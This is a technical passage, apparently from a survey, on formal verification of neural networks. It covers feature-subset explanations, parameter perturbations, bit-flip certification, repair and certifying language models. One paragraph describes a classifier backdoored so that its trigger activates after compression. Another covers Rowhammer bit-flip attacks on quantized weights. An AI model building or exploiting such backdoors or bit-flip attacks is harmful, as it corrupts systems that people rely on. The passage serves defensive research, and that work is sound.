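An ACAS Xu network needs five calls, and a 784-pixel image needs 784. Each call is a full verification problem, and later calls are usually harder because more features vary. Because the calls are very similar, Elsaleh and colleagues include this task among the uses of conflict reuse. With an incomplete verifier, the subset is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features.

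### Why a minimum subset is harder to find

With five inputs, we can find a minimum sufficient subset by testing all 32 subsets. With 784 inputs, there are too many subsets to test, and complexity theory suggests that no method is efficient in the worst case. Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) that, for networks with binary inputs, deciding whether a sufficient subset of at most k features exists is Σ2P-complete.

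Σ2P is the class of yes-or-no problems of the form "is there a choice such that, for every response, some easily checked condition holds?" In our question, the choice is the subset, the response is any setting of the free features, and the condition is the property. "Complete" means the same here as in "NP-complete".

To see why the question is this hard, we can translate a standard Σ2P-complete problem into it. Given a true-or-false formula with variables X1 to Xn and some Y variables, the problem asks whether some setting of the X variables makes the formula true for every setting of the Y variables. Here is one translation:

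1. For each Xi, create two binary features, pi and qi. Fixing pi stands for choosing "Xi is true", and fixing qi for "Xi is false".
2. Create one binary feature for each Y variable. In the starting input, every feature is 1.
3. The property fails if pi and qi are both 0 for some i.
4. Otherwise, it holds if pi and qi are both 1 for some i.
5. In the remaining case, exactly one feature in each pair is 1. Read Xi as true if pi is 1 and as false if qi is 1. The property holds if this makes the formula true.
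6. Ask for a sufficient subset of at most n features.

A subset that fixes neither feature of a pair is not sufficient, because both could become 0. A sufficient subset of at most n features must therefore fix exactly one feature from each pair and no Y feature. A subset of this form is sufficient if and only if the X values it selects make the formula true for every Y. For the formula "X or Y", fixing p is sufficient, but fixing q is not, because then X and Y could both be false. ReLUs can compute "and", "or" and "not" on binary inputs, so a network can express the whole property.

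This makes a minimum subset much harder to find than a minimal one. Deletion finds a minimal subset with only n answers from a complete verifier. No method can find a minimum subset with a polynomial number of such answers unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal.

### Merging neurons to find subsets faster

Bassan and colleagues speed up deletion by running most of the calls on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave alike on the inputs in question and widen the output into a range guaranteed to contain the original network's output. If the property holds for the whole range, it holds for the original network too. If not, they run the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample violates the property there too, the feature must stay fixed. Otherwise the merging was too coarse, and they try again with more neurons. They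 start with 10% of the neurons and add 10% at a time.

The digit network has seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the other two are small convolutional networks. Pixel values could vary by 0.01, except in the color photographs, where they could vary by 0.001. The subset sizes are averages with a time limit of 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for photographs and 10,000 for traffic signs.

| Images | Time, plain deletion | Time, merged neurons | Pixels fixed at the limit, plain | Pixels fixed at the limit, merged |
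|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (784 pixels) | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| Photographs (1,024 pixels) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs (1,024 pixels) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

Given enough time, both versions end with the same subset, so merging gives smaller subsets only because it gets further before the time limit.

Bassan and colleagues also tested subsets from Anchors and SIS, two methods that rely on sampling inputs rather than on proof. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but its subsets were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the photographs. SIS did worse on all three. The test is strict for methods that aim for near-sufficiency, because a subset fails if there is even one violating combination, however unlikely.

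### Freeing many features at once

FAME frees features in batches. Testing each feature separately is not enough, because two features that are each safe to free alone may not be safe to free together. In the worked example with r = 0.4, we can free x1 or x2, but not both. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore use linear bounds to calculate the most that freeing each feature can raise each rival class's score relative to the predicted class's. A batch is safe if the sum of these amounts stays within the limit for every rival.

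They give an example with two rival classes, where the budgets are 10 and 20:

| Feature | Cost for rival 1 | Cost for rival 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

Each of the three features fits within both budgets on its own, but together they would use 12 for rival 1, which exceeds its budget. Choosing the largest safe batch is a knapsack problem and is NP-hard when there are several rivals, so FAME chooses greedily. At each step, it takes the feature whose largest share of any budget is smallest. Here it takes C first, at 30%, and then A, at 40%, after which B no longer fits.

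These drawbacks arise because the bounds loosen as more features vary. FAME tightens the bounds by assuming that at most m features change at once, as in a few-pixel search. It then frees a batch of at most m features, recomputes the bounds, and repeats. Finally, it tests the remaining features in smaller groups or one at a time, still with linear bounds.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, an exact method that tests groups of features with the verifier Marabou. The fully connected networks had only two hidden layers of 10 neurons each. Each pixel could vary by up to 0.05 in the digit images and up to 0.01 in the traffic sign images.

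| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138 s |

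FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and found smaller subsets on three of them, although the paper describes the improvement in size as consistent. FAME can find smaller subsets because VeriX+ only guarantees a minimal subset, and freeing the features in a different order can lead to a smaller one.

They also ran FAME on a small residual network for color photographs, where VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. A single batch freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated batches freed an average of 476 and took about 32 minutes per image. The full procedure should free at least as many, but its reported average is only 241. The two averages probably cover different sets of images, so the size of the final subsets is unclear.

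### Halving the range of a feature

*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) uses "slicing" to mean input splitting, as in branch and bound, which is different from the slices above. The method cuts a feature's range in half for each verification call. This does not change the resulting subset.

Halving a feature's range helps when it leaves a neuron always on or always off in one of the halves. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron computes −x1 + 2·x2, with x1 between 0.2 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. Its sum ranges from −0.3 to 0.8. In the half where x2 is at least 0.35, the sum is never negative, so the solver no longer needs an on/off variable for this neuron.

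They tested networks with 16 neurons per layer on five tables of data with 9 to 25 features, letting free features take any value in their range. The times below are totals over a set of test inputs, for networks with four layers:

| Data | Features | No halving | Three features halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian (credit) | 14 | 6,156 s | 3,867 s |
| Heart-Statlog | 13 | 3,318 s | 1,974 s |
| Glass | 9 | 218 s | 171 s |
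| Auto | 25 | 387 s | 460 s |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 463 s | 626 s |

Halving three features creates up to eight smaller problems, so it speeds up the search only if solving them all takes less time than solving the original. With two layers, halving made the search slower on every data set. Queiroz and colleagues picked the features at random, so a better choice might help more.

### Unrealistic combinations of features

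Letting features vary independently can produce inputs that never occur. Queiroz and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose good loan history and employment guarantee approval, whatever their income and age. If the domain allows every age, the verifier must also check a five-year-old with a job and a good loan history. If the network rejects even one such unrealistic applicant, loan history and employment no longer count as a sufficient subset. The deletion algorithm would then keep age or income fixed as well, even if neither matters for any real applicant.

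This error is on the safe side for proofs. A subset that is sufficient for every combination is also sufficient for the realistic ones, so the guarantee stays true and the subset is at worst too large. The error is not safe for violations, because a violation at an impossible input may be irrelevant to how the network behaves in use.

A small radius avoids the worst combinations, because every input stays close to a real one. Bassan and colleagues call this version more feasible. But a small radius also leaves out large but realistic changes, such as a different income, so the subset explains only why small disturbances don't change the prediction.

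If we know how the features are related, we can add that relation to the domain. Suppose x1 and x2 in the worked example are the lowest and highest temperature of the same day, on a common scale, so x1 cannot exceed x2. With x2 fixed at 0.5, x1 can rise only to 0.5, and g stays at 0.5 for every allowed value of x1. So {x2} becomes sufficient as well, although it was not when the inputs varied independently. A mixed-integer solver can take a linear condition like x1 ≤ x2 directly.

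Nobody can write down such conditions for all realistic photographs. We could search the parameters of an image generator instead, as with camera angle, but the proof would depend on how well the generator represents real images.

Whether an input is unrealistic depends on who or what produces it. A photograph with five pixels of arbitrary color looks unnatural, but a camera with five faulty pixels takes photographs like that, and an attacker can make one on purpose. When a search has to cover such cases, the right domain is one where the searched features vary independently.

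## Searching only some of the parameters

We can also hold the input fixed and ask which parameters (weights and biases) would make the property fail. The property boundary in parameter space is the set of parameter values at which the property changes from true to false for that input.

A parameter search matters when a deployed network may differ from the one that was tested. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lists several causes. Rounding changes every weight slightly, as does variation among the components of an analog chip. Radiation or an attacker can corrupt a single number in memory. Fine-tuning and repair change parameters on purpose. If we already know the new values, we can verify the new network directly. The search is for changes that we can't predict or still have to choose.

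Routine compression can activate a backdoor in a network. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) describes an image classifier trained to behave normally until someone compresses its last layer. Before compression, a white square in the corner of an image produced the attacker's chosen label 10% of the time. After mild compression (from rank 10 to rank 8), it did so 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 85.9% to 85.1%.

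### Changing one parameter at a time

The worked example has nine parameters. Neuron 1 computes x1 − x2, neuron 2 computes x1 + x2 − 1, and the output is 0.5 minus both neurons' outputs. At the input (0.5, 0.2), neuron 1's sum is 0.3 and neuron 2's is −0.3, so neuron 2 is off and the margin is 0.2. The table shows how far each parameter must move, on its own, to bring the margin to zero.

| Parameter | Value | Value where g = 0 | Change |
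|---|---|---|---|
| Output bias | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Neuron 1, bias | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neuron 1, coefficient on x1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Neuron 2, bias | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output weight on neuron 1 | −1 | −1.67 | 0.67 |
| Neuron 1, coefficient on x2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 2, coefficient on x1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron 2, coefficient on x2 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Output weight on neuron 2 | −1 | never | – |

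The output weight on neuron 2 has no effect because the neuron's output is zero. Neuron 2's coefficient on x1 also has no effect until it reaches 1.6, where the neuron switches on. Above 1.6 the margin falls, reaching zero at 2.

Smaller changes are enough if parameters move together. Let a be neuron 1's coefficient on x1, and let −v be its output weight. The boundary for these two parameters is the curve

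v · (0.5·a − 0.2) = 0.5

The parameters a and v both start at 1, and the nearest point on the curve is about a = 1.25 and v = 1.18. Reaching it takes a Euclidean change of about 0.31, compared with 0.4 if only a changes and 0.67 if only v changes.

### One layer or several

How hard the search is depends on which parameters can vary:

- **Last layer, fixed input.** The hidden neurons' outputs are constants, so the margin is linear in the last layer's parameters. In the example it is the output bias minus 0.3·v, and neuron 2 contributes nothing. The nearest crossing takes one division, 0.2/√(1² + 0.3²), or about 0.19.
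- **One earlier layer, fixed input.** The layer's sums are linear in its parameters, and the ReLUs that follow make the margin piecewise linear. The parameters now play the role of inputs, so the methods of the earlier sections apply, with the same worst-case cost.
- **Weights in two layers.** The margin contains products of unknowns, such as v·a above. Even with every neuron fixed as on or off, a linear program can no longer find the lowest margin. Varying a layer's weights along with the network's input has the same effect, because the weights multiply values that depend on the input.

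Biases are easier to search than weights because, when the weights are fixed, no unknown is multiplied by another. We can search the biases of every layer together with the input, and the problem is still piecewise linear.

A fully connected layer is also easier to check than its number of weights suggests. Each weight feeds only one neuron, so if every weight can vary independently within its own range, the neurons' sums also vary independently, and their possible values form a box. Checking the layer is then an ordinary verification problem, with the box as the set of inputs to the rest of the network. In the example, changing all six first-layer parameters by up to t moves each neuron's sum by up to (0.5 + 0.2 + 1)·t = 1.7t, so the property holds for every t below 0.2/1.7, or about 0.118.

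### What products do to the worst-case cost

Wurm proves that deciding whether some choice of parameters and input produces a violation is ∃ℝ-complete. A problem is in ∃ℝ if it can be translated in polynomial time into asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP and is probably larger. The result holds even for networks with no activation function, for which verification over inputs alone takes polynomial time.

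The proof starts from a system of equations whose unknowns lie between ½ and 2. Each equation has the form p + q = r or p·q = 1. The translation is short:

1. Fix the network's input at 1.
2. Give each unknown its own weight on a connection from the input, so that a neuron outputs the unknown's value.
3. For p + q = r, require that equation of the three neurons' outputs.
4. For p·q = 1, add a weight s and use it on two connections. One comes from the input and outputs s, and the other comes from p's neuron and outputs s·p. Require s = q and s·p = 1.

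Suitable weights exist if and only if the system has a solution. The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even when the permitted ranges shrink as the network grows. Wurm shows that no mixed-integer program of polynomial size can encode the problem in general unless ∃ℝ equals NP, so we can't just add the weights as variables to such a program.

Step 4 uses one stored weight in two places, as convolutional layers do. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is as hard when each weight appears only once, or when only one parameter can vary.

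*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Wurm, 2026) proves that no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average over random noise in the parameters, unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently.

### The smallest change in each layer

Evans and Tanner give a formula for the smallest weight change in one layer that produces a chosen set of output scores. If the layer receives the vector z and its weighted sums must change by the vector u, the smallest weight change has Euclidean size |u|/|z|. Finding u means working backwards from the scores, so the formula requires the later layers to be invertible near the current values.

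They tested it on a five-layer network with two inputs, four classes and leaky ReLU activations. Leaky ReLU is invertible because it has a small positive slope where ReLU is flat. For comparison, they trained each layer separately to change the predicted class while penalizing large weight changes.

| Layer | Change from the formula | Smallest successful change from training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 |
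| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.112 |

The formula gives the smallest change that produces the chosen scores, which put the runner-up class just above the original class. Other scores would also change the class, and some might need a smaller change in layers 1 to 4. The figures for those layers are therefore upper limits on the distance to the boundary.

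For changes in several layers at once, Evans and Tanner use a lower limit instead. If L is a Lipschitz constant for how fast the scores change with the parameters, a change that flips the class must have size at least g/(√2·L). In one test on an image classifier, g was 2.55 and L about 564, so the limit was about 0.0032. Removing 10% of the weights changed the parameters by 0.0020, and the class stayed the same. The class first flipped when they removed 17%, a change of 0.0914. They estimated L from the local slope, so the limit is proven only if that estimate holds for all the weights between the original and changed ones.

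### Proving that a layer tolerates rounding

NNV, which finished fifth in the 2026 competition according to Ladner and colleagues, can prove that a property still holds after small weight changes. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest version, which represents the altered layer's possible outputs as a center plus a linear combination of directions, with linear constraints on the coefficients. This representation is exact when only one layer is altered and the input is fixed. Altering several layers requires a relaxation, and the ReLUs after a single altered layer can require one too.

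The test of NNV3 used a digit classifier with five hidden layers and changed one layer at a time. When the fourth layer's weights could change by up to 0.2% of their range, about the rounding error of 8-bit weights, NNV3 proved that 69 of 100 images kept their label. An earlier method proved this for 13. The remaining images are undecided.

The result doesn't show that 69 images would survive rounding the whole network to 8 bits, because that rounding changes every layer. NNV3 also leaves out the rounding that fixed-point hardware does while calculating. Altering a wide layer, or several layers, makes NNV3's linear programs much slower to solve.

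A related method, from *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* by Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, treats the settings of an image filter as unknown weights. It combines blur with separate noise in each pixel, which changes the image but not the network's own weights. The method adds a layer in front of the network. For a fixed image, this layer's output is linear in the blur settings and the noise, so ordinary verifiers can search both together.

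Depending on the network, this search found violations in 65% to 99% of problems, compared with 0% to 20% for pixel noise alone. These figures count only violations that still looked similar to the original image. Duong and colleagues added the noise after the blur, which keeps the problem linear, because blurring an already noisy image would multiply the unknown noise by the unknown blur settings.

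### Certifying against bit flips

A bit flip can change a parameter much more than rounding does. Suppose the worked example stores each parameter in 8 bits, as a whole number of steps of size 1/127. The output bias of 0.5 becomes 64 steps. Flipping its sign bit changes it to −64, and flipping the bit worth 64 changes it to 0. Either flip breaks the property at (0.5, 0.2), while flipping any of the other six bits raises the margin.

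Attackers can flip bits in a network's parameters with Rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses rows of memory until bits in neighboring rows change. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a verifier for such attacks. By default, it assumes that the attacker corrupts only one parameter, because common tools usually flip only one bit.

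Checking every attack separately soon becomes too slow. One of their digit networks has 109,700 parameters, so 8-bit storage allows 877,600 single-bit flips. If the attacker can flip up to four bits of one parameter, there are about 17.8 million possibilities. Flipping one bit in each of two parameters gives about 385 billion. BFAVerifier groups the possibilities:

1. For each parameter, find the range of values that the permitted flips can produce, keeping positive and negative values apart.
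2. Use linear bounds to check the whole range at once. If the check fails, halve the range and try again.
3. Put the parameters that remain unproved into a mixed-integer program, with one on/off variable for each value that a flip can produce.

The program in step 3 avoids Wurm's difficulty because each parameter has only finitely many possible values. Linear constraints can express the product of an on/off variable and a bounded number exactly, so the problem is NP-complete. BFAVerifier can therefore cover a whole region of inputs, which a search over continuous weights could not do without multiplying variables together.

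The linear bounds were up to 30 times as fast as checking each attack separately. The tests covered networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and weights of 4 to 8 bits. For ACAS Xu, Zhang and colleagues used retrained networks because their bounding method could prove few properties of the originals. BFAVerifier lists the parameters it can't prove are safe, and hardware designers could use the list to protect only those parameters.

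A proof that a property holds when one parameter is corrupted doesn't show that it holds when two are. In the 8-bit worked example, flipping the sign bit of neuron 1's coefficient on x2 lowers the margin to about 0.002. Flipping the last bit of the output weight on neuron 1 leaves the margin at about 0.2. Neither flip breaks the property alone, but together they break it by lowering the margin to about −0.002.

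These proofs also apply only to quantized networks. With standard 32-bit floating-point storage, flipping one exponent bit can turn 0.078 into about 10^37. Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers can almost always break such networks, so looking for attacks is more useful than trying to prove none exist.

### Repairing one layer

Repair searches for parameters that make a failing property hold. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Sotoudeh and Thakur showed that a linear program can find the smallest change to one layer that repairs the network at a list of chosen inputs. A small change helps preserve the network's correct behavior on other inputs but doesn't guarantee it.

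In the worked example, the same idea can repair the whole square. Suppose we want a margin of at least 0.1 everywhere and may change only the output layer. The margin is linear on each triangle, so it is enough to check the triangles' corners. Write B for the output bias, and −v1 and −v2 for the output weights. The corners give three conditions:

- B ≥ 0.1
- B − v1 ≥ 0.1
- B − v2 ≥ 0.1

The smallest repair in the maximum norm changes each parameter by 0.3, raising B to 0.8 and lowering v1 and v2 to 0.7.

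Changing an earlier layer would move the folds and their corners. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by keeping two copies of the weights. The original copy determines which neurons are on, and the repaired copy computes their values. The linear regions therefore don't move, and the output is linear in the repaired layer's weights.

The result is no longer an ordinary ReLU network, and its output can jump at a fold. For example, raising neuron 1's bias by 0.1 only in the repaired copy makes its output jump from 0 to 0.1 as x1 passes x2. A property can then change from true to false without the margin ever being zero, so a verifier that assumes the network is continuous might give wrong answers.

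More recently, Wurm considers the general problem of repairing at most k parameters, in any layers, so that the property holds on a whole region. If the parameters are restricted to a finite grid, the problem is in Σ2P, as is finding a minimum sufficient feature subset. If the parameters are continuous, it is in a class one level above ∃ℝ. Some tools search continuous values and round the result, but rounding can undo the repair, so the rounded network must be checked separately.

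A verifier can reuse parts of an earlier proof when a network changes. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the splits from that proof. Fine-tuning often changes the last layer, and the paper derives limits within which the splits still work for such changes. For example, the proof for the box around (0.25, 0.5) had three cases, with lowest margins of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.4. If fine-tuning lowers the output bias by 0.1, all three margins stay positive, so the same splits prove the property again.

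### What a choice of parameters can miss

Sometimes the application determines which parameters to search. Someone who fine-tunes only the last layer needs to search only that layer, while a memory fault can affect any layer. When the choice is open, Evans and Tanner suggest using their formula to find the most sensitive layers. In their five-layer network, those were the last two.

Checking layers separately misses changes that need several layers. For the worked example at (0.5, 0.2), we can compute how far every parameter in a group may move before the property can fail:

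| Parameters that vary | Number | Largest safe change in each |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 3 | just below 0.154 |
| First layer | 6 | just below 0.118 |
| Both layers | 9 | just below 0.064 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, a verifier can prove that each layer is safe when only that layer's parameters vary. But if both layers vary by that much, the margin can fall to −0.12. As with input features, a violation found by varying some parameters is still a violation when all of them can vary, but a proof of safety covers only changes to the parameters that varied.

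Choosing individual parameters by their gradient can also miss ones that matter. Neuron 2 is off, so the gradient for its bias is zero, and a gradient ranking would put that bias last. But in 8-bit storage, flipping the bias's sign bit changes it from −1 to about 0.01, which switches the neuron on and lowers the margin to about −0.5. This is why BFAVerifier checks every parameter over the full range of values that the flips can produce.

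Fixing the input also restricts the search. At (0.5, 0.2), the output bias can fall by almost 0.2 before the property fails, but at (0.7, 0.5), where the margin is 0.1, a fall of 0.1 makes it fail.

When a search covers only some of the parameters, a successful proof applies only to networks whose other parameters keep their stored values. Splitting on only some neurons in branch and bound doesn't narrow the proof in this way. A verifier that splits on 20 of 300 neurons still bounds the effect of the other 280, so if it succeeds, the proof covers every input in the region. Limiting the splits can, however, leave a property undecided.

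## Applying these searches to language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Inputs in the earlier sections could change by arbitrarily small amounts, but a token can only be swapped for a different one, so most of the earlier methods need a substitute.

### Searching token sequences

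With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, sequences of 20 tokens. This is more than the 10^90 on/off patterns of an ACAS Xu network. Checking every small change to one particular sequence is more realistic, but only for very small changes:

| Tokens changed, out of 20 | Sequences | Time at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^6 | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 4.7 × 10^11 | 15 years |
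| 3 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 4.5 million years |

The margin jumps from one sequence to the next, so there may be no sequence where it is exactly zero, and no nearest crossing in the earlier sense. The closest equivalent is a pair of sequences that differ in one token, with the property true for one and false for the other. Such a pair always exists between a satisfying and a violating sequence of the same length, because we can turn one into the other by replacing one token at a time. For 20 tokens, bisection on the number of replacements finds a pair in at most five runs. However, the sequences in between are mostly nonsense, because they join the start of one sentence to the end of another.

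The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding or removing a "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and then the answer should change. Replacing one word with a synonym should make little difference, but when Ladner and Althoff (2026) did this in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, the next token predicted by GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, changed in 21% of cases.

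### Judging generated text

For a single next token, the margin is the same as for a classifier with one class per token. But most properties people care about concern a whole answer, such as "the answer contains no instructions for making a weapon". The model writes an answer one token at a time, usually choosing each token at random from the likely ones. The same prompt can produce an acceptable answer one time and a violation the next, so the property needs a threshold, such as "at most 1% of answers to this prompt are violations".

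A judge, usually a person or another model, has to decide which answers are violations, so the boundary a search finds depends on the judge's errors as well as on the model. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a violation, and the judge catches 90% of violations but also flags 1% of acceptable answers. The judge will flag about 1.01% of all answers, roughly 100 times the true rate. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged answers will be real violations, so a search for flagged answers will mostly find the judge's mistakes. Taking more samples won't reveal a kind of violation that the judge never recognizes.

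In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues give a guarantee that accounts for the judge's errors. Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. With high confidence, that answer provably stays the same when the input changes by less than some radius. Generated answers rarely match word for word, so a second classifier, the judge, compares them. The guarantee requires a known limit on the judge's error rate, and it covers only the smoothed system, not a single run of the original model.

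### Proving a property over a box of embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token or a sentence. Embeddings can vary continuously, so the earlier methods apply to them. The competition benchmark safeNLP, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, works as follows:

1. Take a sentence and generate variations that keep its meaning, for example by having a language model rephrase it.
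2. Use a network called Sentence-BERT to embed them all.
3. Find the smallest box that contains these embeddings. It has 30 dimensions.
4. Try to prove that a small classifier gives the correct class everywhere in the box.

One of the two classifiers recognizes people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognizes medical questions.

The 662 violations that α,β-CROWN found on this benchmark in 2026 are points in a box, and there may be no sentence at any of them. A 30-dimensional box has about a billion corners, far more than the sentences used to build it. The worked example shows the problem if we treat x1 and x2 as a sentence's embedding. If a sentence is at (0.1, 0.1) and its paraphrase is at (0.7, 0.3), the margins are 0.5 and 0.1, so both satisfy the property. But the smallest box around them also contains (0.7, 0.1), where the margin is −0.1. The straight line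 between the two sentences contains no violation, so a proof would have been possible with a tighter shape than the box.

A proof has limits too. It covers a new paraphrase only if the paraphrase's embedding falls inside the box, which isn't guaranteed. The box may also contain embeddings of sentences with a different meaning, for which the "correct" class is wrong. *NLP Verification* (2024) calls this mismatch between regions of embedding space and meaning the embedding gap. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT, which does most of the language processing.

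A box of token embeddings can also only contain sequences with the same number of tokens. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) presents a verifier that also handles edits that change the length. It relies on rewriting a one-layer model as a network that reads one token at a time.

### Bound propagation through GPT-style models

GPT-style models are transformers, which combine information from different tokens through a step called attention. For each token, attention computes a score for every token it can draw on, by multiplying two vectors that both depend on the input. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted average. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) names the multiplication of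 input-dependent vectors as a reason transformers are hard to verify.

Linear bounds on a product are loose. If x and y both range from 0 to 1, the tightest linear bounds place x·y between max(0, x + y − 1) and min(x, y). At x = y = 0.5, the product is 0.25, but the bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.5. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026) presents adjustable linear bounds for products and uses them to prove many robustness properties that earlier methods could not.

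Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid linear bounds for these products. They write each number in the embeddings as its original value plus ε times a variable between −1 and 1. The attention scores are then quadratic formulas in these variables, and the formulas are exact if the scores are computed directly from the embeddings. Their method also uses the fact that the attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.8, 0.1 to 0.5, and 0.1 to 0.3. The ranges alone allow the first two weights to both be 0.5. But the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.1, so the second is at most 0.4 and the first token always gets the most attention.

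For deeper layers, the method replaces all the earlier layers with a linear approximation around the original input, plus an error term. The table shows how often the method certified that a result stays the same when every embedding coordinate can change by up to ε. The "attack" column shows how often a search found no change, which is an upper limit on how often any sound method could certify the result.

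| Model and result | ε | Certified | Attack found no change | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, sentiment of a sentence | 0.002 | 95% | 98% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2, next token against 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90% | 90% | 18 s |
| GPT-2, most-attended token in layer 1 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 s |
| GPT-2, most-attended token in layer 2 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 medium, most-attended token in layer 2 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 2,700 s |

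In the second layer of GPT-2, CROWN certified only 0.2% of cases and interval bounds 26.9%.

The 90% rate for GPT-2 comes from 50 inputs, with the predicted token compared only with its most likely alternatives. When Zhang and colleagues included the rest of the 50,257-token vocabulary, using a much cruder bound, the rate fell to 40%. They also estimated the error term for the deeper layers from samples and multiplied it by a safety factor of up to 2. They describe the results as sound, and attacks on 450 combinations of input and ε found no false certificates. But a sampled error term can be too small, so these certificates are strong evidence but not strict proof. The first-layer results don't depend on sampling.

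The changes are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues report that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest token swap. A box that small contains no other token sequence, so the certificates show that GPT-2 tolerates slight numerical noise but don't cover any change of wording.

Ladner and Althoff use larger sets, which for each token contain the embeddings of its synonyms and all mixtures of them. They report that verifiers can't yet handle a full language model on such sets, so they check one layer at a time. They check whether a layer's output differs by at most δ from the output of a simpler network, which researchers use to interpret the layer. They use bisection to find the smallest provable δ, as in the search for a critical radius. Retraining the simpler network with verification in mind reduced the provable δ by about 90% in one GPT-2 layer.

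Combining such proofs into one for the whole model would require each layer's possible outputs to fit inside the set that the next proof covers. In that same layer, the set was about five times too small.

### Changing the model to suit the verifier

Another approach is to replace the parts of a transformer that are hard to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a model the size of GPT-2 that uses leaky ReLU activations and sparsemax, a piecewise linear alternative to softmax. Its 25 normalization steps originally divided by a quantity that depends on the input. Over another 5,000 training steps, the researchers gradually replaced each normalization with a fixed linear formula. The model's average prediction error rose by only 0.0087, to 3.2056. Attention still multiplies quantities that depend on the input, so the model as a whole is not piecewise linear, and a solver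 for ReLU networks cannot handle it without changes.

### Shortened proofs for very small transformers

If a transformer has few possible inputs, running it on all of them proves how accurate it is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs that use an explanation of how the model works. They studied one-layer, attention-only transformers whose task is to output the largest of K numbers. The proofs give a lower bound on accuracy, or equivalently an upper bound on the violating share.

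For example, suppose a model should output the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Each number has a fixed attention score that rises with the number, and its weight is proportional to e^score. The model outputs the number with the most total weight. The hardest case is one copy of the largest number and three copies of the number just below it. The model is still right if the largest number's score is higher by more than ln 3, or about 1.10. If all 63 gaps between neighboring scores are larger than this, the model is always right, so 63 comparisons can replace 16.8 million runs.

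Now suppose the gap between 40 and 41 is only 0.5. The shortest proof has to count as a possible error every sequence that contains a 40 and has 41 as its largest number. A longer proof can take into account how many times each number appears, and it shows that the model is wrong only when there is one 41 and at least two 40s.

| Proof | Possible errors | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the 63 gaps | 20,174 | at least 99.88% |
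| Compare the gaps and count copies of 40 and 41 | 484 | at least 99.997% |
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 484 | exactly 99.997% |

In a trained transformer, the scores do not follow such a neat rule. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding the model better makes proofs shorter, and that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. The main obstacle was small, patternless deviations from the explanation. A short proof has to assume the worst about each one, and together these assumptions can make the bound useless. The researchers also couldn't much shorten the part of the proof about how attended tokens affect the output. They suggest that estimates of typical behavior could replace worst-case bounds, but the results would no longer be proofs.

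*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) names two later papers that use compact proofs and recommends the method for comparing explanations of a model. An explanation scores well if it leads to a proof that is short and tight.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

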